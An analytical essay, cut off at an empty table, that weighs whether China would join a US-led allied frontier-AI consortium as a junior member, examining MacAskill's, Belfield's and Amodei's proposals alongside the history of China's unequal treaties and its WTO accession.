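# Whether China would accept junior membership in a US-led AI body

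## What China would be asked to join

Several writers on AI governance have proposed that the United States and its allies build the most capable AI systems together, in one organisation with its own rules, and let other countries join later. Such an organisation is an allied consortium, a joint body founded by the US and its allies to develop or control frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at a given time). Of the countries that might join later, China matters most because it has the strongest AI industry outside the US. It would join as a junior member, with fewer votes, fewer rights or heavier duties than the founders, under rules it had not written.

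No allied consortium exists, so nobody has yet offered China a place in one. In November 2026 officials from ten countries, including the US, Japan, India, the UK and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer or misuse, as Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, a US-led grouping that guards technology but does not develop it jointly. Two months earlier the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, but this is still only a proposal. European countries have gone furthest towards building a joint institution. Telecompaper's *EU countries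 team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a public-private lab with over €1 billion in initial funding, due to start work in the second quarter of 2027. One of the lab's aims is to rely less on American and Chinese providers, so it is unlikely to become a US-led body.

The offer to China exists only in papers, and their versions of it differ a good deal. Beijing might refuse one and accept another.

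### Why start without China

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do) would be quicker to negotiate and easier to run with a handful of allies. The report, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, draws this lesson from Intelsat, the US-led organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small. AGI would have large military uses, export controls may limit what the US can share, and governments that already trust each other with intelligence would have fewer problems to solve. The report acknowledges that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war. As a compromise, it proposes starting with a few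 founders who have full access to the technology, then offering a wider group non-founding membership with more limited access.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the project should hold at least a short monopoly on AGI, so that its builders can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking them. He thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. He prefers a coalition of democracies to a purely American project because he doesn't want any single country to control AI far beyond human ability.

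The monopoly, though, holds only if China joins or stops training its own frontier models. If China continues, the plan loses one of the two benefits from which MacAskill expects most of the gain. His plan therefore depends on Beijing's answer more than its few lines on China suggest.

A project under the United Nations would be more likely to include China from the start, which MacAskill counts in its favour. He still ranks it lower because he thinks it is less feasible, expects it to require more concessions to authoritarian countries, and fears stalemate in the Security Council. A proposal by other writers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would skip the allied stage and have the US and China lead jointly.

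### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" is the most concrete of the allied proposals because it includes a draft treaty in plain English. But MacAskill describes it as closer to work in progress than to Forethought's usual publications, does not plan to take the research further, and is sure that many of the specifics are wrong.

Nine countries would found the project. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the world cannot make advanced chips without their companies. MacAskill wants a group of democracies to band together first, to gain bargaining power, and then strike a deal with Washington. All other countries would get an invitation afterwards.

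The draft treaty invites China by name. MacAskill gives it a lower rank than the founders only because he presumes that the US would not accept China as a founder. He does not argue that China would behave badly in that role or that it has too little to contribute.

MacAskill's proposal does, however, make a concession to China over Taiwan. Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC is for now irreplaceable in the supply chain, so Taiwan ought to be a founder by the same logic that brings in the Netherlands and South Korea. MacAskill leaves it out to make China more likely to take part, though Taiwan could join later as a non-founding member under the name Chinese Taipei. China would thus get something it cares about before negotiations with it began, but it would have to sit in the same organisation as Taiwan if Taiwan joined.

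In return, members give up frontier training of their own. No member may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations, the usual measure of the computing used to train a model) unless the project approves and can check that the model is not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The ceiling is about fifty times the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, based on the figure in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024). The project can move the ceiling as algorithms improve.

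China could also stay out and remain "in good standing". To qualify, a country must verifiably keep below the same training ceiling and must not launch cyberattacks or other aggression against members. It then receives:

- a fraction of the project's profits, and a fair share of resources that AI makes newly valuable;
- paid access to those models that the project chooses to open up, and the right to trade in products that AI has developed;
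- a commitment that nobody will use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty.

A country that loses good standing loses all of this, and the members stop AI-related trade with it. MacAskill's list of what the US could gain from the project includes promises from other countries not to supply chips to states outside good standing, such as "potentially China, Russia".

Membership looks less valuable than one might expect, because the training ceiling, the heaviest duty for a country with its own frontier companies, applies to China whether it joins or merely stays in good standing. Joining adds a return on whatever China invests, the right to buy frontier chips, and some influence over decisions. Access to the chips would matter a lot to a country that has spent years under US export controls. The value of the influence depends on how much China's votes count.

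### Counting the votes

Under weighted voting, members hold different numbers of votes, usually in proportion to how much they pay in or how much they use the organization. This is common. The law professor Eric Posner lists the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the UN Security Council in *Voting rules in international organizations* among the bodies that require more than a simple majority, sometimes with weighted votes and sometimes with vetoes.

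MacAskill's project allocates votes by equity. The US holds 52%, and the eight other founders hold 15% between them. The plan reserves another 10% for countries in good standing, with half split equally among them and half divided by population. Non-founders can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies and individuals can also buy shares, but those shares carry no votes.

The plan deliberately lets the US settle most decisions alone, since they need only a simple majority. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the plan's core idea as granting other countries "meaningful influence over only a relatively small number of decisions". These major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and include the choice of company to build the AI, limits on the values it is trained to follow, when to deploy a model, enforcement, and amendments to the treaty. The plan's main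 text also requires agreement from two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes.

The draft is unclear on whether the 10% reserve carries votes. It makes vote share proportional to equity and excludes only the shares of companies and individuals, which would give the reserve votes. But it also lists influence over decisions as a benefit that members receive and non-members in good standing do not, and the main text gives governing board seats only to countries with more than 1% of the investment. These provisions suggest the reserve has no votes. The table therefore shows both readings. It also assumes the best case for China, in which China buys every share on sale.

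| Holder | If the reserve votes | If the reserve has no votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 57.8% |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | 16.7% |
| Countries in good standing (reserve) | 10% | none |
| China, holding everything on sale | 23% | 25.6% |
| All nine founders together | 67% | 74.4% |
| Needed for a major decision | 66.7% | 66.7% |

If the reserve votes, the nine founders hold 67% of the vote, a third of a percentage point above the two-thirds line. That margin may be an accident of round numbers, but it means that the founders, if they all vote together, can pass anything over the combined opposition of China and every country in the reserve. If the reserve does not vote, the founders clear the line easily.

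A blocking minority is a share of votes large enough to stop a decision that needs more than a simple majority. The US has one by itself, but China needs at least one founder on its side. The plan does not say how the eight smaller founders divide their 15%. If they hold equal shares, a little under two points each, China needs one of them when the whole reserve votes its way, three when the reserve splits evenly, and four when the reserve has no votes. Under the main text, four dissenting founders can already stop a major decision without China's 23% or anyone else's votes, because only five of the nine would remain in favour.

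Under the appendix version, which omits the head count of founders, the US and China could pass any major decision over the objections of all eight allies, since their votes, 52 and 23, add up to 75. China's votes would therefore be useful to Washington whenever the allies opposed it. The allies seem very unlikely to sign that version, and the head count in the main text protects them from this outcome.

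China could reach at most 23%, and only by buying out India, France and every other latecomer. Its own part of the reserve would add less than one percentage point, because China has about a sixth of the world's people.

The founders also hold powers that buying equity does not bring. Half of the project's data centres are in the US and half are in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country have access to kill switches. If the engineering allows it, the project encrypts its models and divides the pieces among the founders, so that unlocking a model requires two-thirds of them to agree. China could hold 50% more votes than the eight allies combined and still have less control than they do.

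The draft's list of major decisions omits the training ceiling and permission to train above it, which would probably trouble Beijing more than anything described so far. On a plain reading, both need only a simple majority, so the US alone could decide how large a model a Chinese company may train.

### Two other versions: Belfield and Amodei

Belfield would not invite China. His US-led partnership would bring together American companies and a group of allies that includes the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, some European states and Taiwan, which is not among MacAskill's founders. The partners would share the cost of training runs, which Belfield expected to reach tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks IMF-style weighted voting is unlikely because it risks gridlock or a vote that goes against the US. He considers it more likely that the US government would make the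 decisions, while informing and consulting the allies and companies, whose leverage would be the threat to leave.

Bringing a rival's own projects into this partnership "seems unlikely" to him because the risk of espionage and theft would be too high. He acknowledges that the arrangement would continue to keep China from the cutting edge, as chip restrictions do now, and that China would probably object to it as it does to the export controls. He proposes instead an agreement between the partnership and its adversaries, modelled on the START treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. The partnership could share some information about its training runs, pass on redacted test results, and perhaps open its sites to inspection. He argues that a joint project suits such an agreement better than a national one because it has to tell its own members what it is doing, which would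 make it harder to hide a training run or plan a surprise attack.

This makes China a party to a treaty, though without a vote or a seat. In one respect that is better than MacAskill's junior membership, because a state that signs an arms control agreement negotiates its text.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes a broader strategy. An "entente" of democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay rivals' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share in the benefits of AI (the "carrot") to countries that support its strategy to promote democracy. As more of the world signed up, the entente's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off agreeing to "give up competing with democracies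 in order to receive all the benefits". Amodei does not mention votes or seats for a rival that accepts.

Amodei's later version, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), is closer to a membership organisation. The coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards. Each state would keep authority over its own affairs, but the standards include rejecting AI-powered repression and adopting safeguards against it, which would put a condition on how the Chinese Communist Party governs at home. The coalition would also deny chips to non-members and organise its members' defence against adversaries' AI. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but says that if it does not, the coalition will be well placed to contain the regimes that stay repressive, and Beijing would read an invitation with that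 in mind.

*The Hopium Wars* calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to US national security, arguing that if the US races China to AGI "the only winners will be machines". This objection applies more to Amodei's plan than to MacAskill's. Amodei's offer becomes attractive only once the democracies are ahead, so China's incentive to race is strongest in the years before it is supposed to give in. MacAskill's project is also meant to be well ahead, but it offers non-members equity and trade from the beginning if they hold back.

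### Four ways of being junior

"Junior" covers several different disadvantages, and a country can suffer one without the others.

Having *fewer votes* is the easiest form of junior status to see and measure. A member's percentage matters less than which decisions it can block. A member with 20% of the votes can veto decisions that need 85% but has very little power over those that need two-thirds. In MacAskill's project, China would lack a veto even if it bought every share on sale. In Belfield's partnership, the allies have no formal votes either, so a lack of votes would not set China apart from Japan.

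*Heavier duties* means that a member must do or give up more than the founders. MacAskill's draft applies the same training ceiling to all members, including the US and China, but the effect is unequal. The project contracts its work out to one or more companies, and MacAskill's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An American company that had to stop its own frontier training could resume it inside the project, on American soil, while a Chinese company would have no such assurance. Amodei's conditions on repression also set one standard for everyone, which some governments already roughly meet and others would have to change to meet.

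*Closer inspection* is about who inspects whose data centres and whom the inspectors answer to. In MacAskill's plan, every member accepts oversight of its large training runs by an organisation that the founders control. The founders also vote on whether a non-member is still in good standing, and the non-member may have no say in that vote. Belfield's version could be more even-handed, because the US-led project would itself be monitored and would have to reassure China, among others.

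China would have no part in writing the rules of any body that it joined after the founding. The allies would negotiate the treaty, and China could only accept or decline it. It may not get that choice, because under MacAskill's draft a two-thirds vote can keep out an applicant that is willing to pay and obey the rules. The draft's terms are interim, and a permanent arrangement must replace them within five years of the arrival of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. China could hope to bargain over the permanent terms as a member. But if AGI had arrived by then, the founders would already have built it, and the draft does not say who would write those terms.

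## Unequal treaties and how Beijing uses the idea

Chinese officials have an old term, *unequal treaties*, for agreements that other countries write and China can only accept or decline. It refers to the treaties that gave foreign powers special rights in China between 1842 and 1943. In China's view, foreigners imposed these treaties by force or pressure, and the duties fell mostly on China. If Beijing turned down junior membership in an allied consortium, it would probably explain the refusal in these terms. It is harder to establish whether the memory of the treaties would cause the refusal.

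### What the treaties did

Historians usually count the Treaty of Nanjing as the first unequal treaty. British and Chinese envoys signed it aboard the British warship HMS Cornwallis on 29 August 1842, after Britain won the First Opium War. The English text in the USC US-China Institute's *Treaty of Nanjing (Nanking), 1842* has thirteen articles.

| Article | What China had to do | What Britain had to do |
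|---|---|---|
| I | Keep the peace and protect British subjects | The same for Chinese subjects |
| II | Let British merchants live and trade in Guangzhou, Xiamen, Fuzhou, Ningbo and Shanghai | Post consuls there, who would see that the merchants paid Chinese duties |
| III | Cede Hong Kong Island for ever | Nothing |
| IV | Pay $6 million for opium that its officials had seized in 1839 | Nothing |
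| V | End the monopoly of a few licensed Chinese merchants and pay $3 million towards their debts | Nothing |
| VI | Pay $12 million for Britain's costs in the war | Deduct ransoms that its forces had taken from Chinese towns since August 1841 |
| VII | Pay the whole $21 million by the end of 1845, with 5% interest on late instalments | Nothing |
| VIII | Free all British prisoners | Nothing |
| IX | Pardon Chinese subjects who had worked for or dealt with the British | Nothing |
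| X | Publish a "fair and regular" tariff and limit duties on British goods moving inland | Nothing |
| XI | Correspond with British officials as equals | The same |
| XII | Accept British garrisons on two islands until it had paid in full and opened the ports | Leave Nanjing and the Grand Canal after the first instalment, and stop blocking trade |
| XIII | Ratify, and apply the treaty in the meantime | The same |

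Only Articles I, XI and XIII of the Treaty of Nanjing bind the two sides equally. In the other articles, Britain mostly promised to stop fighting, and British troops were still on Chinese soil when China made the later payments. The word "equality" appears once, in Article XI, which governs how British and Chinese officials should address each other in letters. Britain used the treaty to settle its own grievance about unequal treatment.

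Article X names no tariff rate and leaves blank the percentage at which it caps inland duties. The burden came from later agreements, which fixed import duty at a uniform 5% of a good's value and stopped China from raising it alone. In the 1870s Guo Songtao, China's first minister to Britain and France, noted that those countries and the US charged much more on their own imports, up to 100% on some goods, according to the historian Dong Wang's *The Dissemination of International Law and the Study of the Unequal Treaties*. The movable training ceiling in MacAskill's draft treaty is a similar clause, because its limit can change after signing.

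The Treaty of Nanjing does not include two of the most resented features of the system, foreign courts and the most-favoured-nation clause. Britain obtained both in 1843, when it signed supplementary treaties with China at Humen on trade in the five ports, as the Hong Kong history site Chiculture describes.

Foreign courts rested on *extraterritoriality*, the rule that a foreigner in China answered to a court of his own country. Wang illustrates it with a gambling crackdown in Shanghai in June 1929, when police in the foreign quarters arrested about three hundred people for the same offence. A Chinese court gave some 160 Chinese defendants either 50 days in jail or fines of $200 to $450. The British court could convict only by using a law from the reign of Henry VIII, and it just ordered the British gamblers to stay away from gambling places. The Spanish court cautioned its nationals and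 let them go, because Spanish law apparently allowed this form of gambling. Two Russians went before the Chinese court, because the Soviet Union had given up its extraterritorial rights in 1924, and each got 50 days and a $200 fine.

A most-favoured-nation clause entitled its holder to any right that China granted to anyone else. If France won a concession, Britain and the US received it too, without giving anything in return, and China got no matching entitlement. The clauses also made concessions very hard to take back, because as long as one power kept a right, every other power with a clause could claim it. China therefore had to persuade all of them to give it up.

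By the 1900s China had accepted more than five hundred such treaties, according to *China in the age of unequal treaties*. It also lost more land, including Kowloon, opposite Hong Kong Island, which it ceded under the 1860 Convention of Peking (included in University of Hong Kong Libraries' *Cession of Hongkong*). Japan got rid of foreign courts in 1899 and Turkey in 1923. China had to wait until 1943, when it was fighting Japan alongside Britain and the US.

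Some historians find the usual account of China as purely a victim too simple. Eileen Scully, whom Wang quotes, calls extraterritoriality a "complex balancing act" in which foreign governments, their citizens in China, local elites and opportunists all fought for advantage. The Chinese lawyers who attacked the treaties were less interested in these complexities than in whether the treaties were valid.

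### Inequality and coercion in law

Chinese writers began using the phrase "unequal treaties" widely only in the 1920s, some eighty years after the Treaty of Nanjing, when the Nationalists and the Communists were competing to lead a national revival. *The Discourse of Unequal Treaties in Modern China* (2003) traces how the phrase became a political symbol in that period. It worked as a slogan without an exact definition, and the lawyers who tried to define it had trouble.

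In 1931 Tseng Yu-hao, then president of the high court of Anhui province, defined unequal treaties as those made in "the Orient with Christian powers" at a time when nobody seriously defended territorial sovereignty. This identifies a place and a period but gives no test for a new treaty, and Tseng acknowledged that the concept was vague. Reciprocity, which features in both his argument and a 1925 study by Liu Shishun, is a better test. European states had once granted one another's nationals special legal privileges on a mutual basis. They then imposed such privileges on Turkey, China, Japan and Siam while giving those countries' nationals nothing comparable in Europe. MacAskill's training ceiling passes this test, at least on paper, because it binds the US as well. The founders' power to vote on other countries' good standing fails it, because those countries have no vote on the founders'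 standing.

Tseng tried to get China out of its treaties by invoking an established doctrine that a treaty lapses once the circumstances behind it have fundamentally changed. International law had no rule against unequal treaties as such, and it still has none. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) lists the grounds on which a state can escape a treaty it has signed, including error, fraud, corruption of its representative, and coercion. Article 52 makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter, but a treaty whose terms are merely unequal remains binding.

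There are practical reasons for the distinction. A court can investigate whether an army threatened a government, but it has no agreed way to decide how unequal a treaty must be to be invalid. States are also rarely equal in power when they negotiate, so a rule against inequality would put many treaties in doubt.

When governments negotiated the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1968 and 1969, the Soviet Union and many developing countries wanted "force" to include political and economic pressure. The conference kept the narrower wording and condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. Del Negro (2017), in *The validity of treaties concluded under coercion of the state*, calls non-military coercion one of the biggest unresolved problems in treaty law and argues that the convention widened the gap between how weak and strong states see it.

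The convention would not have invalidated the Treaty of Nanjing either. It does not apply to treaties made before it took effect, and in 1842 no general rule of international law barred a state from going to war to enforce its demands.

Wang Tieya, China's most prominent international lawyer, accepted that states differ in size and power but denied that this could justify different standing in law. He called legal equality "a safeguard" for small and weak states. On his view, China can accept that America is stronger, but it should not accept a lower legal rank. Weighted voting is a harder case because it writes a difference in power into the rules.

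The Common Programme, China's provisional constitution from September 1949, required the new Communist government to examine the treaties that the Nationalists had made with other countries and to recognise, abolish, revise or renegotiate them depending on their contents. This let Beijing present itself as having ended the old treaty system while leaving it free to keep whatever was useful.

Chinese officials later came to value international law as a tool. In December 1996, at the end of a Central Committee seminar on the subject, President Jiang Zemin urged senior officials to master it as "a weapon" for defending China's interests and national pride, Wang reports.

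### What officials say now

The "century of humiliation" is the usual name for the period from the First Opium War to the Communist victory in 1949. Chinese leaders still refer to it on national occasions. In July 2021, at the Communist Party's centenary, President Xi Jinping described the "intense humiliation" that followed the Opium War and credited the party with ending it.

In diplomacy the same grievance usually appears as a demand for *sovereign equality*, the principle in the UN Charter that all states have equal legal standing. Xi put it first in the Global Governance Initiative, his 2025 proposal for reforming international institutions. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025) defines it as including a right to participate and make decisions in global governance "as equals". The paper also asks governments to avoid all "discriminatory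 and exclusionary arrangements" and lists AI among the areas where new rules should rest on extensive consensus. An allied consortium that wrote its charter before inviting China would violate all three principles.

In *Deeply Understanding the Major Historical Significance of the Global Governance Initiative* (2025), Foreign Minister Wang Yi attacks countries that deal with others from a "position of strength" and calls for the redress of historical injustice. But he also asks for reform of quotas at the International Monetary Fund and of voting powers at the World Bank. He does not ask either body to give every country the same vote. China also holds one of the five vetoes on the UN Security Council and has not offered to give it up. In practice, then, Beijing's idea of equality allows weighted votes and special privileges, provided that China's own weight seems fair to it.

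*More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper released by China's State Council Information Office on 17 June 2026, attacks "exclusive governing clubs" and accuses unnamed countries of carving out spheres of influence as they did in past centuries. It doesn't use the phrase "unequal treaties" or mention humiliation. On AI, it calls for openness, shared outcomes and equal rights. At the press conference for its release, Zhou Haibing, a senior planning official, said that China had firmly rejected closed and exclusive development models and "technological monopolies", as Zhao (2026) reported in *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*. MacAskill wants his project to have such a monopoly temporarily.

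Such principles are easy to publish, and Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) questions whether China will commit the resources to match its ambition. The white paper itself says that China is actively trying to join the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, so Beijing has chosen to be a late applicant to a trade pact whose members wrote the rules without China and must all approve its entry.

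### The South China Sea ruling

Beijing is much less flexible when outsiders rule on its territorial claims. In 2013 the Philippines brought a case against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined. On 12 July 2016 a tribunal in The Hague found no legal basis for China's "nine-dash line" claim to most of the South China Sea (Teng-Westergaard, *Manila Marks a Decade of the South China Sea Ruling*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry declared the award "null and void" the same day (*Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2016).

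China's position had not changed ten years later. In its anniversary statement of 12 July 2026, the ministry called the award "a worthless piece of paper". In 2006 China had used its right under the convention to exclude disputes over maritime boundaries from compulsory settlement, and the ministry argues that the tribunal overrode this choice and so acted without China's consent. The tribunal had concluded that the questions before it fell outside the exclusion. The ministry also says that China accepts no "imposed solution" on territory or maritime boundaries.

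The case is weak evidence about unequal terms of entry, since China joined this convention willingly and has stayed in it. It is better evidence that China may sign a treaty with a disputes procedure and later reject a judgment on a matter it considers vital. An AI body whose founders could rule on a Chinese data centre would have to plan for that possibility.

The identity of the judges would make it worse. Fourteen governments backed the award in July 2026, in a joint statement that Global Affairs Canada released. They include seven of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan, all but the Netherlands and South Korea. One of the seven is Japan, which would vote on China's good standing under the plan. Japan also issued its own statement on the award. The Chinese ministry replied, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on Japanese Foreign Minister's Statement* (2026), that Japan was in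 no position to pass judgment, and brought up its conduct in the Second World War.

### Does the aversion bind?

On one view, the memory of the treaties limits what any Chinese leader can sign. Zheng Wang's book *Never Forget National Humiliation* examines how history teaching in China has shaped national identity. The Communist Party claims credit for ending the humiliation, so critics can attack it whenever it appears to accept more. Premier Zhu Rongji faced such a backlash in 1999 over the trade concessions he had offered Washington. This wariness predates the party. After negotiating a commercial treaty with Britain in 1902, the official Zhang Zhidong complained of more than sixty meetings in eight months, with every clause fought over for fear of losing more sovereignty.

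The rival view is that leaders invoke the treaties when this is useful and drop the subject when the terms on offer are favorable. Dong Wang's book *China's Unequal Treaties* gives this view some support. According to the publisher's summary, she argues that competing political forces told and retold the story of the treaties to build unity and strengthen their own claim to rule. Beijing also denounced the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory for years before joining it.

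Hong Kong is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that China's aversion to unequal arrangements is absolute. Britain gained Hong Kong through the first unequal treaty, and the People's Republic left it in British hands for 48 years, during which the colony was a valuable source of trade and foreign currency. But Beijing never accepted the treaties as valid, and it insisted on full sovereignty when it took the territory back in 1997. In a comment on Wang Jianlang's *Unequal Treaties and China*, the historian Richard J. Smith writes that the Chinese government and its citizens saw the return as washing away a century of shame.

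Refusals alone don't show whether the aversion to unequal treaties is a real limit or a tactic, because a government would turn down a bad deal whatever its history. Offers that were clearly unequal but also clearly profitable are more informative. If Chinese leaders turned several of these down, or made large concessions to have the inequality removed, that would suggest a real limit, whereas signing them and keeping domestic critics quiet would suggest a tactic. Records showing that negotiators worried about another unequal treaty before they decided would be much stronger evidence than speeches made afterwards, but few such records are public, so outsiders have to rely mostly on the speeches.

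Beijing can appeal to equality and still bargain. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 26, 2026*, a reporter asked about new American tariffs of 20% on Chinese goods, which Washington said could double if talks failed. Guo called for consultation based on "equality, mutual respect and mutual benefit" and urged both countries to carry out what their presidents had already agreed.

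The evidence so far best supports the view that Beijing's aversion to unequal treaties makes it demand more in return for accepting unequal terms, and comes close to ruling out agreement when territory or an outside judgment is at stake. Beijing seems quite willing to discuss a smaller vote. Inspection by an organisation that the founders control, and a limit on AI training that Washington can change, look much closer to the old grievances over courts and tariffs.

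The Treaty of Nanjing is a poor comparison for an offer that China is free to decline. In 1842, refusing meant continued war. China today has a far better *outside option*, meaning what a state can get if it stays out of an agreement. If it joins on poor terms because it expects to gain, it can defend the decision at home as its own choice, and it can usually leave later.

Economic pressure, such as the denial of chips in Amodei's plan, blurs this difference. A court would be unlikely to void an agreement China signed under such pressure, but Chinese officials could reasonably call it coercion, and many developing countries would agree. The charge is weaker against MacAskill's plan, because China could stay in good standing without joining.

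## Joining the World Trade Organization on harsher terms

China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) is the best reason to think that Beijing might accept junior membership in a US-led AI body. China took on many duties that no other member had, and it let other members treat its exports worse than they could treat anyone else's. It signed anyway, after 15 years of negotiation, because its leaders expected to gain more than they gave up.

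China was an original party in 1947 to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, but the Nationalist government withdrew after losing the mainland. On 10 July 1986 Beijing asked to resume that status, and GATT's members set up a working party on the request the following March, according to the report posted by the US Commerce Department's Enforcement and Compliance office. The Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989 interrupted the talks. When the WTO replaced GATT in 1995, China had to apply again, this time as a new member.

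A country applying to join the WTO is in a weak position. The WTO's founding agreement says a country joins "on terms to be agreed" and sets no limits on those terms. The law professor Julia Qin (2003), in *“WTO-Plus” Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System*, calls this a loophole. The rules of conduct are supposed to be the same for every member, but existing members can write extra rules for an applicant, which has no vote until it joins.

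### What China wanted

In the 1990s Chinese goods entered the US at normal tariff rates only because the US government renewed that status each year, and Congress debated it every time. The Minnesota Daily, a student newspaper, described making the status permanent as China's main reason for joining the WTO. WTO members owe each other most-favoured-nation treatment without a yearly vote. The treaty powers had once used such clauses against China, but this one would bind both sides. In 2000 Congress passed a law to make the status permanent once China had joined.

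The political scientist Joseph Fewsmith (1999), in *China and the WTO*, adds several other motives, drawing partly on anonymous interviews in China that year. About 40% of the economy was linked to foreign markets, and the Asian financial crisis had made it harder to export and to attract foreign investment. A new round of trade talks was about to open in Seattle, and Chinese leaders preferred helping to write the next rules to facing stricter entry terms later. They also worried that Taiwan might join first.

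Some Chinese leaders wanted the pressure that membership would bring. Premier Zhu Rongji was at first cool towards the WTO because he thought China's state-owned companies could not cope with reform and foreign competition at once. When those companies resisted his reforms, he came to see foreign competition as a way to force them to change or close. Donald Clarke's *China's Legal System and the WTO* similarly describes the whole accession as part of a larger strategy of economic reform. This makes China's concessions look smaller than the legal text suggests. A government does not give up much when it promises foreigners reforms it already wants, and it can blame the foreigners when the reforms hurt.

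### Zhu's offer and the anger at home

China most needed to satisfy the US, the largest member. Washington wanted China to join as a developed country, with little time to adjust, while Beijing wanted the easier terms open to developing countries. For years China's offers fell well short of American demands, partly because Li Peng, premier until 1998, had little enthusiasm for opening the market.

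President Bill Clinton wrote to President Jiang Zemin, apparently three times, in November 1998 and February 1999 to urge a deal. An enlarged meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, seems to have approved broad concessions in late February. Zhu was due to visit Washington in April.

Shortly before he left, Zhu discussed the offer in an interview, published in USC's *Premier Zhu's Interview with Peter Kann, 1999* (1999). He said that even Americans could not have imagined such concessions three or five years earlier. China would open its closed telecoms industry to foreign investors, who could hold 25% to 30% at first and more later, and in banking and insurance it had gone beyond the original American requests. But it would not give foreigners control of telecoms companies or open its main class of shares to them. He also insisted that China was "not begging"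 to join and had done well enough outside.

Zhu then said he was very worried that the Chinese people might accuse him of "trading in principles". He had no deal to defend yet, but he was bargaining in public and had good reason to make his concessions sound dangerous. The events that followed suggest he was not exaggerating much.

Clinton's advisers disagreed about whether to accept Zhu's offer. His foreign policy and trade advisers wanted to close the deal. His domestic advisers, including Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, argued that Congress would reject it unless it gave more protection to American unions and to industries that competed with China. Clinton sided with the domestic advisers and asked his negotiators to get longer protection for textiles and stronger assurances against import surges. He turned Zhu down on 7 April, in a two-and-a-half-hour meeting at the White House. In their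 *Joint United States-China Statement* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1999), Clinton and Zhu welcomed "significant progress" and acknowledged that important issues remained open.

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that negotiates American trade deals, then posted 17 pages of China's concessions on its website. Fewsmith thinks it wanted to rally American business and stop China from backtracking. American companies protested the refusal, and within a week Clinton telephoned Zhu. They agreed to resume talks in Beijing by the end of the month, according to a second joint statement in the Public Papers of the Presidents. But people in China could now read the concessions that Zhu had offered and Washington had declined.

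Ministries that expected to lose from the deal began to oppose it openly, and the minister responsible for telecoms reportedly offered to resign. Internet writers and student demonstrators called Zhu a traitor. Some older officials compared the government's acceptance of globalisation to the conduct of Wang Jingwei, who headed Japan's puppet government in occupied China. Others called Zhu's compromises the "new 21 demands selling out the country", after the demands Japan made in 1915 to try to bring China under its control. Fewsmith doesn't name anyone who made this last comparison, so this is evidence that the phrase was in use but not of how many people agreed with it.

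On 8 May American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Serbia. Washington called the bombing an accident, but many Chinese officials did not believe it. The trade talks stopped. Jiang told an internal meeting that China had waited 13 years to join and could wait another 13.

Fewsmith's account suggests that the humiliation was largely in offering so much and being refused, with the details on an American website. The episode therefore doesn't prove that no Chinese leader can accept unequal terms. Fewsmith finds that Zhu had stayed within his instructions, or very nearly, and thinks Zhu would have come home to applause, some of it feigned, if Clinton had said yes. Zhu's reforms had made him many enemies, and Li Peng took the opportunity to attack him. Critics in the military were really aiming at Jiang, who had backed the offer.

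Clinton called Jiang in October and again on 6 November, then sent his negotiators to Beijing. Chinese officials disputed 15 items on the American list, including whether foreigners could own 51% of a telecoms company or only 49%. *Behind China's World Trade Organization* reports that the talks nearly collapsed, but the two sides signed on 15 November after six days of hard bargaining. Press reports suggested the deal was about as strong as the one Clinton had rejected. He had gone back to negotiate for textile protection and a safeguard against import surges, and both ended up in China's terms of entry. The backlash had delayed the deal by seven months and badly weakened Zhu, but China still had to accept the clauses aimed at it.

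### The terms that singled China out

China still had to settle with other members before the WTO's ministers approved its entry at Doha on 10 November 2001. It became a member on 11 December. The WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001) contains the protocol, the treaty that set out the terms. Qin found that the final version copied the protocol language of the November 1999 US-China deal almost word for word, so much of it was American work.

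Qin calls the terms that gave China less protection than other members had "WTO-minus". They mostly concern *trade remedies*, the duties and limits a country may place on imports to protect its own producers. The table lists these terms, along with the special reviews China also had to accept.

| Term | What other members could do | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
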